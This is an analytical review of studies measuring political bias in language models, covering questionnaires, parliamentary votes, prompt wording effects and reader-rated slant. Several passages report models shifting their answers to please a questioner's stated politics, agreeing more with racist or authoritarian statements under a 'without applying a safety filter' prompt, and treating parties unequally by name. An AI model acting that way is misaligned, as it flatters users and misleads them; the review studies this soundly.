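The choice of statements explains part of that gap. GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT proposition that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with the survey statement that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as a left-wing answer. Many supporters of a generous welfare state also expect recipients to look for work, though Faulborn and colleagues present the two responses as opposites. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which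 of these views the questionnaire covers.

The method has its own weaknesses. All 11 models are old, and the two people who assigned the left and right labels agreed well but not perfectly. Testing the survey on people also doesn't show that it works on language models. The World Values Survey has collected answers from the public in many countries, but the formula doesn't use them, so its zero is no closer to an average voter than the PCT's.

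### Placing models among real parties

Parliamentary votes can define a political centre specific to one country. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. They told models to vote "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option for the Spanish motions.

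To turn the votes into a position, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a party's two ratings from its votes. As a check, they predicted each party's ratings from a regression fitted to the other parties, and the predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation. They then applied the same regression to each model's votes. A model's position is therefore a weighted sum of its answers, as on the PCT, but the weights come from how real parties vote.

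The second scale combines culture and authority, as the PCT's social axis does. Experts on European politics find the combination useful because many parties' positions on the two go together. This is a partial defence of the PCT, because an axis that mixes two traits can still separate real political camps, as long as nobody treats it as a pure measure of either trait.

The models' positions varied by country. In the Netherlands they scored between about 4 and 6 on the economic scale and between 5 and 6 on the cultural scale, close to the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties, which score between 1 and 2 on culture. In Norway they were further left and close to the Labour Party and the Socialist Left. In Spain they were near the Socialists and two Catalan parties, and slightly further right on economics than in the other two countries. Chen and colleagues summarise these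 positions as centre-left economics with liberal-progressive values, but that describes the Dutch cultural scores poorly, since they are at or just past the middle of the scale.

A simpler comparison from the same study makes the models look more left-wing. When the researchers counted how often each model voted the same way as each party, agreement was highest with left-wing and green parties and lowest with the far right in all three countries, including the Netherlands. Part of the difference may come from the regression, which was trained only on parties. A model that sides with the left on some motions and the right on others, in combinations that no party uses, can end up in the middle of the map without being moderate. Counting matching votes can also mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. The study did not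 test reversed versions of the motions, which would have exposed this tendency.

The method can also detect unequal treatment of political parties, which no opinion questionnaire measures. The researchers presented the same motions again with a party's name attached and recorded how often the model's vote changed. Support fell most consistently when the name belonged to a conservative or far-right party, especially with GPT-4o mini. Because the proposals were the same, the drop shows unequal treatment rather than a lean.

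The regression has thousands of votes as inputs but is fitted to just nine to 15 parties. The models had to take a side, which brings back the problems of forced choice. They were also small or old, and the best known were GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5. Parties sometimes vote tactically, for instance to hold a coalition together, while a model responds only to the text. Even so, a Norwegian reader can more easily check a statement such as "votes most like the Norwegian Socialist Left" than a coordinate of -5.

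### Scoring refusals separately

Both of these methods work poorly on a model that declines to take a side. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, can treat the tendency to decline as a separate trait. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied it to 105 statements about American economic and social politics. They tested GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and left-wing and right-wing fine-tuned versions of each. All six models responded to every statement 105 times in free text. Another model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement and a category for declining to answer.

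Their first calculation considers only whether the model declined. In standard form, the probability is

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}{1+e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow negative probabilities.) Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to decline. Each statement has its own $\beta$, the level of $\theta$ at which a model declines half the time, and its own $\alpha$, which sets how sharply the statement separates models that tend to decline from those that tend to answer. If $\alpha$ is 2, a model one unit above $\beta$ declines 88% of the time and a model one unit below declines 12% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the statement separates the models much less sharply. The software estimates all these values together from the answers.

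The second calculation uses only the answers that took a side and gives each model a separate left-right score. It also estimates from the data how far apart neighbouring answer options are on each statement, whereas the PCT fixes the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" in advance.

The unmodified GPT-3.5 and Llama declined to answer 92.55% and 55.02% of the time, respectively, while the fine-tuned versions declined between 0.4% and 13%. When the unmodified models did answer, their scores fell between those of their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that some commercial models, ChatGPT in particular, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

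How often the models declined to take a side is a valuable result, because a forced-choice test would have hidden it. The data do not fully support the conclusion about bias. GPT-3.5 took a side in only about 820 of some 11,000 answers, and these may come mostly from the less contentious statements. Its apparent balance also depends on the two extremes it was compared with, which the researchers built by fine-tuning and by instructing the models to reflect "leftist and progressive" or "conservative and traditionalist" values. A more extreme right-wing version could have moved the middle of the scale. The study meets a common rule of thumb for sample size by counting 630 responses to each statement, but those come from only six models, and repeated answers from one model do not count as independent respondents. The researchers describe the work as a pilot.

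### What two numbers leave out

Two axes lose information even when they are perfectly calibrated. In Sakhawat and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are less than half a point apart on the PCT map, so they look politically almost identical. On 8Values, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 scored 75 for economic equality and Claude 65, a gap of more than a third of the distance between the highest and lowest scores among the 26 models. GPT-4.1 was also nearly nine points higher on societal progress and seven points further toward the international side of the diplomatic scale, which the PCT has no separate axis for. The four-factor German study showed that people's attitudes don't fit neatly on two axes either.

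Sakhawat and colleagues also make a statistical argument for using more dimensions, but their separation scores don't favour four dimensions overall. When they sorted the models into two groups, the groups were more clearly separated in the four dimensions of 8Values than on the PCT map, with scores of 0.42 and 0.34. For every number of groups from three to nine, the separation was clearer on the PCT map. The examples of individual models still favour four dimensions.

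*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the PCT's coarse map misses the richness of open-ended political reasoning, but defends it as a consistent and manageable basis for comparing many models. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on a range of questionnaires. Ranking models requires less of a test than locating their positions, because if every model takes the same questionnaire under the same conditions, one can score further left than another even if nobody knows where the true centre is.

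How consistently different questionnaires rank models depends on how far apart the models are. Faulborn and colleagues compared the PCT's ranking of their 11 models with the World Values Survey's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite ones. It was 0.71 on economics and 0.6 on culture, which means that 47 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both questionnaires for economics and 44 for culture, with the rest reversed. In Sakhawat and colleagues' averages for 26 models, Grok 4 was furthest to the right on economics on all three questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest to the left on the PCT, but 17 of the other models were further left on 8Values.

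## Where models land, and how far the wording decides it

Researchers have tested dozens of models with many questionnaires since the weeks after ChatGPT's release, and have placed chatbots on the left-libertarian side of the political map. The main objection is that a model can move two or three points on that map when a tester rewords the question. Both findings are well supported, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how big these shifts are compared with the lean.

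### The early audits

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, questioned ChatGPT in December 2022. They started with the 38 policy proposals on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website where voters agree, disagree or stay neutral on each proposal and then see how well each party matches them. They also used 30 statements from a Dutch equivalent, StemWijzer, and the 62 from the PCT, which makes 130 different statements. The paper counts 630 because ChatGPT answered the German and PCT statements six times each: twice as written, then once each in reverse order, with polite phrases added, with "not" inserted, and in Spanish.

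A party's match is its average score over the statements, where identical answers score 1, opposite answers score 0, and a neutral answer paired with a definite one scores a half. ChatGPT matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, and the Nationalists worst, at 38.2%. Some of its answers differed from the Greens'. For example, it opposed a general speed limit on motorways and supported restricting asylum to victims of political persecution.

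ChatGPT agreed with 20 of the 38 statements and disagreed with only five, so it may simply tend to agree. But according to the published table of party positions, someone who agreed with all 38 statements would match the Greens at 63% and the Nationalists at 50%, a much smaller gap than ChatGPT's. When the researchers inserted "not" into every statement, ChatGPT still matched the Greens at 75% and the Nationalists at 38%. Smaller differences are less reliable, since repeating the original prompts unchanged lowered the Greens' match to 65.8%.

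The paper's finding that ChatGPT was 13.7 points more favourable to the Socialists than German voters is misleading. The researchers turned the matches into vote shares by dividing each party's match by the total for all six parties. A respondent who matched all six equally would therefore give each a sixth of the vote, and would appear about 11 points too favourable to the Socialists because few Germans vote for them.

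ChatGPT scored as left-libertarian on the PCT all six times. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it scored 30% to the left on the PCT, but 16.9% to the left on another quiz and 2.8% to the right on a test of political coordinates. This suggests that the PCT shows the lean more strongly than some other tests do.

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. The average PCT coordinates were -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social one, with standard deviations between models of 1.74 and 1.63. Most of the other tests also put most models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrists. Another quiz showed a clear lean on economics but none on authority.

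Rozado's scripts repeated a question up to ten times if the model gave no usable answer. GPT-4's replies were unusable 33% of the time, so some of its score comes from questions it had at first declined.

Scores changed little when a chatbot retook a test. The typical standard deviation was 6.7% of the average score, or about a quarter of a point for a model at -4. Wording may still matter, because Rozado drew a new opening and closing phrase at random for every question, and any shifts to the left and right would largely cancel over a whole questionnaire. They would not cancel in this way if a tester used the same phrases for all 62 propositions.

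### Newer models and the exceptions

Maxim Lott, the executive producer of Stossel TV, runs a website, Tracking AI, that gives the PCT to leading chatbots every day. The prompt tells the chatbot to choose only from the four options listed and encourages it to justify its choice in two to five sentences. If a chatbot declines ten times in a row, the site notes the refusal and scores the last answer it gave on an earlier day, so a chatbot that stops answering keeps its old place on the map. The site's 2023 summary describes every major chatbot as economically left-wing and fairly libertarian, with Claude among the most moderate and Google's Bard among the furthest left.

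Using the same prompt every day is a sensible way to detect change. If a chatbot's average jumps in one week and stays there, the wording cannot be the cause. The design is less suited to establishing where a chatbot stands, because it doesn't show how far a different prompt would have moved the average.

Grok has been the most persistent exception. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs*, a later round of four tests, still found leading models left of centre, but Grok-3 was closer to the centre on average. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test of the updates that followed. By 11 July 2025, more than half of Grok's answers to an ideology survey had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.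 These shifts offset each other, so a single left-right score would have partly hidden them. Sakhawat and colleagues later found Grok 4.1 Fast on the economic right, while 31 of the 33 models they tested were left-libertarian. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in a free-text test.

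Most other recent audits also find that models lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found all six of its models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, left of centre on the PCT and on Pew's typology quiz. It also compared each model's answers to 1,540 Pew survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions overall, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones. The lean is modest on ordinary survey questions and much larger where the parties are far apart. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), a study of written answers, all eight models were again on the libertarian left, though the size of the lean depended on how the researchers measured it.

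The strongest recent challenge comes from Switzerland. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer, and compared them with 184 elected members. All 66 models clustered tightly to the left of parliament's average position. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. One declined almost every time. The other eight no longer agreed most with the left, and five of them agreed most with the Centre party. The eight models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote, while their agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only six points.

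Barmettler concludes that a model's lean on abstract questions does not predict its position on concrete proposals. But a model may simply be repeating referendum results from its training data. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including some decided by less than a percentage point. All the votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so the training data may have included many of the results. If centrist parties usually back the winning side, a model that repeats those results will look centrist.

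Two of the models mostly voted no. Grok 4.20 approved only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. On the PCT, rejecting everything would have made it look libertarian.

### The case against reading a score as an opinion

Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies up to February 2024 that had used the PCT on language models. Ten of them pressed the model to pick an option, and only three tested anything beyond repeats of the same prompt. Their objection to this practice has three premises:

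1. Models respond differently when nobody forces them to choose.
2. Their responses also depend on how the tester forces them.
3. Their answers change when the tester rewords the question but keeps its meaning.

If all three are true, one score from one prompt does not show a stable opinion.

The experiment without forcing supports its premise well, at least for models of that period. Of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B picked an option most often, but for only 76% of the propositions, and the smallest Llama 2 model did so for 6.5%. Most of the 100 unusable replies that the researchers read were substantive, with 63 arguing for both sides and 22 for one side. Only six were refusals.

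The researchers tested four instructions for forcing an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned such consequences. One version of GPT-3.5 complied more as the pressure rose, and the GPT-4 models hardly complied at all. The experiment measured how often models gave usable answers, so it does not show that a model changes sides under a different kind of pressure. The choice of instruction can still alter a model's coordinates, because it determines which propositions have an answer to score.

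Rewording had the clearest effect on the coordinates. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on" and "State your opinion on", and tried them on the two models that complied best. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) with one version and (-3.2, -4.4) with another. Mistral moved from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5). Each model moved about three points, more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass site's map for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across the ten versions on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

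Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten versions. The experiment also ran at temperature zero, where a tiny change in probability can flip a recorded answer, so it probably exaggerates how much the models' underlying preferences moved.

Röttger and colleagues also report that the models gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers when they wrote freely, but the evidence for a political shift is weak. Every switch went from agreement to disagreement. Disagreement is the libertarian answer to 72% of the social propositions, so a general turn toward disagreement would look libertarian whatever its cause. The shares of social switches that went in the libertarian direction, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral, are close to that figure. The shares of economic switches that went right are based on small counts, four of six for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten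 for Mistral.

The three premises are enough to reject an exact score taken from one prompt, but they don't show that the direction of the lean is arbitrary. The rewording experiment is some evidence that it isn't. Röttger and colleagues place the models between a single stable character and a collection of many, because some answers stayed the same however they asked, while others varied as if drawn at random. They recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting of the test.

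### Three hundred versions of the test

The ten wordings in that experiment differed only in the opening question, while the 300 versions of the test in *Navigating the digital spectrum* also varied the language, instruction and layout. The larger models' average position was still left-libertarian when they were given no political instruction.

Language was among the strongest influences. It often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, where the figure is a standard deviation across the 14 languages. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an average economic coordinate of -2.73, so a shift of 0.8 would leave it at about -1.9 or -3.5, left of centre in both cases. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

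These figures are closer to Röttger and colleagues' three-point swings than they appear. Among ten normally distributed values, the highest and lowest are on average about three standard deviations apart. In the rewording experiment, the largest differences between coordinates on each axis were 1.7 to 2.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation between half a point and one point.

Translation probably causes much of the movement between languages. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted the coordinates about as much as French and German did, so the effect does not simply grow as a language becomes rarer in the training text. Models told to take a political role also kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every language. The researchers conclude that the models apply one broadly shared political map across languages. They never told a model which country its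 user lived in, so the study cannot show how a model would adapt to a Slovenian voter, only how it responds to a question in Slovenian.

Language can matter much more when it identifies one side of a dispute. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them conflicts between countries, such as Greece and Turkey's dispute over the Aegean islands. They reworded the questions, added arguments for one or both sides, and translated the questions into the languages of the countries involved. The models kept their positions through all these changes in 118 of 216 cases. Translation changed positions most often, and models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. In Barmettler's referendum study, the consistency of a model's votes across Switzerland's four national languages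 ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

Instruction wording and answer format also affected the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* used five phrasings of the instruction and four kinds of answer key, such as capital letters or numbers, and reversed the order of the options. For the seven models above one billion parameters, nearly all these changes had a statistically detectable effect on both axes, though with thousands of test versions per model, even small effects are detectable. Putting the options before the question, for instance, consistently mattered less than changing the language. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly closer to the centre. Compressing the model to save memory had the smallest effect on the larger models.

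### Wordings that change more than the wording

Some prompts moved the models much further, but they also changed the task. One of the introductions in *Navigating the digital spectrum* tells the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing, this introduction moved all 12 tested variants toward the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The economic coordinate moved by less than a point.

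The individual answers suggest that the models had become more likely to agree with statements in general, rather than with authoritarian ideas in particular. On a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", average agreement rose by 1.32 for a statement of racial superiority, 1.22 for one praising the efficiency of one-party states, and 1.20 for the claim that astrology explains many things. Agreement counts as authoritarian on most of the social propositions, but on the economic ones it counts as left-wing about as often as right-wing. A general rise in agreement would therefore produce a large social shift and a small economic one.

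Telling a model about the questioner's politics had a similarly large effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* began some prompts with the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the study's short PCT scale, which runs from -2 to +2, GPT-5 moved from -1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from -1.26 to +0.73. Five of the six models crossed the centre, while GPT-4o stopped at -0.50. On 500 partisan survey questions, the share on which models were closer to Democrats fell from 70-77% to 14-43%.

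A matching sentence about a progressive Democrat raised that share only to 85-93%. When no questioner was identified, the models predicted 75% of the time that the person asking wanted the Democrats' preferred answer. According to the paper, part of the measured lean therefore comes from the models trying to please that person.

This is plausible, but the results could have other explanations. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the questioner, but a model could also read it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. The researchers also point out that the models furthest to the left shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. But they measured each shift from the model's starting position, so if the sentence moved every model to about the same place, those that started further left would have shifted more, whether the cause was sycophancy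 or role-play.

Either way, the result limits what a model's default coordinate can predict. The coordinate describes the model's answers to someone who has revealed nothing about their politics, and a user who mentions voting Republican may get quite different answers.

### Letting the model write before it chooses

A model may also reach a different answer if it can write out its reasoning first. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested this in English. The model wrote a free-form answer to each proposition, the researchers added a phrase such as "Final answer key:", and the model then assigned probabilities to the four options. The most likely option matched the position stated in the text in 95% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75% for the smallest model.

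Ordinary chat moved the models' average coordinates further into the left-libertarian quadrant than choosing directly did, with shifts of -0.65 on the economic axis and -0.72 on the social axis. The uncertainty across models was large enough to include no shift. The shifts were larger, at -1.91 and -1.54, when the Qwen models used their "thinking" mode, in which they work through the question at length before answering. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures.

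A comparison of Qwen's thinking mode with its ordinary chat mode is better supported because it uses many more matched prompts. Thinking moved the economic coordinate left by 0.33 points on average. The social coordinate moved an average of 0.20 points toward libertarian, but one of the four models moved the other way. Most of the 1.91-point economic shift is therefore hard to attribute to thinking itself, and probably comes from writing an answer first or from the small sample.

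Results in thinking mode also varied less from prompt to prompt, with the typical cloud of points covering about half the area. The centre of the cloud moved too, so thinking mode did not simply measure the same position more accurately. The two modes used different temperature settings, which could account for some of the difference in both position and spread.

On economics, the two models Röttger and colleagues tested moved somewhat to the right when writing freely, while the newer models moved left. Models in both studies moved toward the libertarian end, but neither study provides a reliable way to convert a multiple-choice score into a score for written answers.

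### The lean in the individual answers

An average coordinate could come from a few heavily weighted propositions, or from a habit such as disagreeing with everything. Directional agreement, the share of answers that point toward a chosen side (0.50 by chance), helps rule these out. With no political instruction, the shares pointing left or libertarian were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Economic | Social |
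|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The smallest Gemma model scored at chance level, so its central position is noise. It stayed near the centre even when the researchers told it to adopt a political role.

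The share rises with every increase in size in both families. A model has to understand a proposition before its answers can lean in any direction, and the larger models respond to the content more reliably. The rise therefore doesn't have to mean that larger models are more committed to the left. Even the largest Gemma model scores only 0.71 on 18 economic propositions, which means that about five of its answers point to the right.

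The social scores also show that chatbots' tendency to disagree cannot fully explain why they look libertarian. A model with only that tendency would score 0.50, while the largest models in the two families score 0.70 and 0.69. The tendency may still exaggerate how libertarian their coordinates are.

The standard errors of these scores are below 0.01, but they measure only how much the scores vary with the prompt, not with the choice of propositions, because the researchers repeated the same 62 propositions hundreds of times. If each of the 18 economic answers were a coin toss, a score of 0.71 or more would not be extraordinary, so one model's economic result is weak evidence of how it would answer a different set of economic questions. The Nolan Test and the Swiss referendums show that another instrument can give a different result.

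The direction in which capable models lean on the PCT is well established. Except for some versions of Grok, they answer mostly on the left-libertarian side when the prompt contains no political cue, and changes of phrasing, language and layout rarely reverse that. Their exact position is much less certain. If changing the prompt moves a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two different prompts given to the same model will produce coordinates about 0.8 points apart on average. A one-point gap between two chatbots, each tested with a single, different prompt, is therefore weak evidence that they differ. Averaging over 300 prompts reduces the uncertainty to about 0.04 points, but the result is still specific to that set of prompts.

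## Slant in ordinary written answers

Most people ask a chatbot to explain an issue or draft a letter rather than choose from a list of options, so any slant appears in the prose of its reply. Slant can come from which arguments an answer includes, how much space each one gets, which words it uses for contested things, or what it recommends, even if the answer contains no false statements. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two models' answers on whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

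Researchers have used ordinary readers, human coders, counts of partisan phrases and other language models to decide which answers are slanted. These methods don't always give the same result, even on which company's models are the most slanted.

### What American readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked Americans to judge the slant of models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed participants the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, on which people may accept the same facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

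On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

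The study's strongest evidence is that Democrats as well as Republicans noticed a slant, since Democrats have little reason to imagine a bias in their own favour. If only Republicans had noticed it, the result might have reflected their own politics more than the models' answers.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, in which readers rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models. This is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire results of Sakhawat and colleagues, who found Grok 4 further right on economics than any of the 25 other models they compared. The two studies may have used different versions of Grok, but a model's questionnaire score is still a poor guide to how readers will perceive its answers.

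Readers can report how an answer strikes them, but they can't reliably tell whether it is accurate. Hall accepts that a correct answer may look slanted and that a neutral-looking one may be wrong. The study reduced this problem by asking mostly about values, so it provides little evidence about subjects such as vaccines, where one side's usual position may conflict with the facts. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. People may want neutrality, but readers may also call an answer slanted because they dislike it. Harrison says surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model.

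### Counting the phrases of Congress

Counting phrases takes little work, and no one has to read the answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, bases one of its four measures on the language of American politicians. It covers 20 chatbots, six base models, and two models deliberately fine-tuned to have political leanings, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

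Rozado counted every two-word phrase in the remarks that members of Congress made between 2010 and 2022. For each phrase, he calculated a χ² statistic, which is large when one party uses the phrase much more than the other. To remove congressional jargon, he dropped phrases that rarely appear in the New York Times, then kept the 1,000 most Democratic and the 1,000 most Republican. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican phrases include "southern border" and "tax increases". Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, for a total of 5,160 texts per model.

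To compare a model's use of these phrases with each party's, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. For frequencies $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means it writes more like a Democrat. Suppose there were only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "tax increases". Democrats use them in a ratio of 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and the model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is about 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is -0.09.

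All 20 chatbots scored on the Democratic side, and the base models did too, but by much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with the ratings of AllSides, an organisation that classifies outlets from left to right.

RightwingGPT was fine-tuned to be right-wing, and the other methods confirmed that it was, yet it used Republican phrases only slightly more often than Democratic ones. This raises doubt about whether a score of zero is neutral. Rozado suggests that the Democrats' phrases, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English. If so, writing with no political preference would score as Democratic. The measure would still be useful for comparing models, but a negative score would be weak evidence that a model is left of centre. A phrase count also does not distinguish support from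 criticism, since an essay attacking the minimum wage can repeat the phrase as often as one defending it.

Rozado used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for two further measures. It labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and found mostly left-leaning views in every chatbot's output. It also rated the texts about public figures as negative, neutral or positive, and the chatbots tended to write more positively about figures on the left. This comparison assumes that the politicians and journalists on the two sides deserve equally positive descriptions on average, which nobody has established. The fourth measure was a set of three forced-choice questionnaires, on which the chatbots again averaged left of centre.

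Rozado then combined the four measures into one ranking by converting each result to standard deviations from the average and taking the mean. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked as the most biased chatbots, and xAI's Grok as the second least biased. Four months later, readers in the perceived-slant study rated Google's models closest to neutral and xAI's second furthest from it. Different versions of the models may explain part of the reversal, but how much is unknown because the judges also changed.

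### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the perceived-slant study's questions to six newer models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The system prompt for every question began "Write no more than 30 words. Write at the 9th grade level." It also prohibited using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The original study had used the same instructions with a higher word limit. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

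OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It favoured replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. The Decoder reports that the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the rest of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources.

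Each of the 30 answers counts for 3.3 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's 80% means 24 answers, and Claude and Grok are one answer apart. Treating the questions as a random sample of political topics gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be chance, but the models between them could easily change order with other questions. The Post also asked each question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable, so the models were consistent on these questions but might answer others differently.

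A human coder can explain every label, but has to start from somebody's definition of left and right. On the question about conquest, supporting it counts as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. Another question reads "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?", and few conservatives would describe their own position as opposing academic freedom. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so omitting the right-leaning argument is not always a fault.

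The labels also record only whether an argument appears. A model could mention both sides and recommend the left-wing policy every time, and still count as perfectly balanced.

OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its results. Anthropic replied that most people don't use Claude this way, and that Claude normally has more room for context.

### Removing the restrictions

A later replication tested that objection on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's full prompt it found similar results, including 38.0% left-only answers for Claude. It then removed the restrictions in stages, and the left-only shares fell each time:

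| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

The effect of the system prompt is convincing, because the first three rows use the same 30 questions, but the reason for it is less clear. The line about the title seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because "essay" suggests writing that argues for one side, though the difference was within the margin of error.

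However, an answer can present both sides within the 30-word limit, as Gemini's did 93% of the time. A tight limit makes a model leave something out, and GPT-5.5 usually left out the right-leaning argument. The Post's figure is therefore a reasonable measure of slant in very short answers, but a bad estimate of the slant in what ChatGPT users normally read.

The last row of the table also changes the questions. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The percentages imply that 19 questions remained, with 95 answers per model. GPT-5.5 gave 15 left-only answers out of 95 on those questions, and 36 out of 55 on the 11 that the filter removed. There is a good case for the filter, since a question that doesn't divide the parties cannot show much about partisan slant. But the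 30% threshold is arbitrary, and the replicator set it after the Post had published its results. A slightly different threshold could also change the result noticeably, because so few questions remain and the 15 left-only answers could come from as few as three of them.

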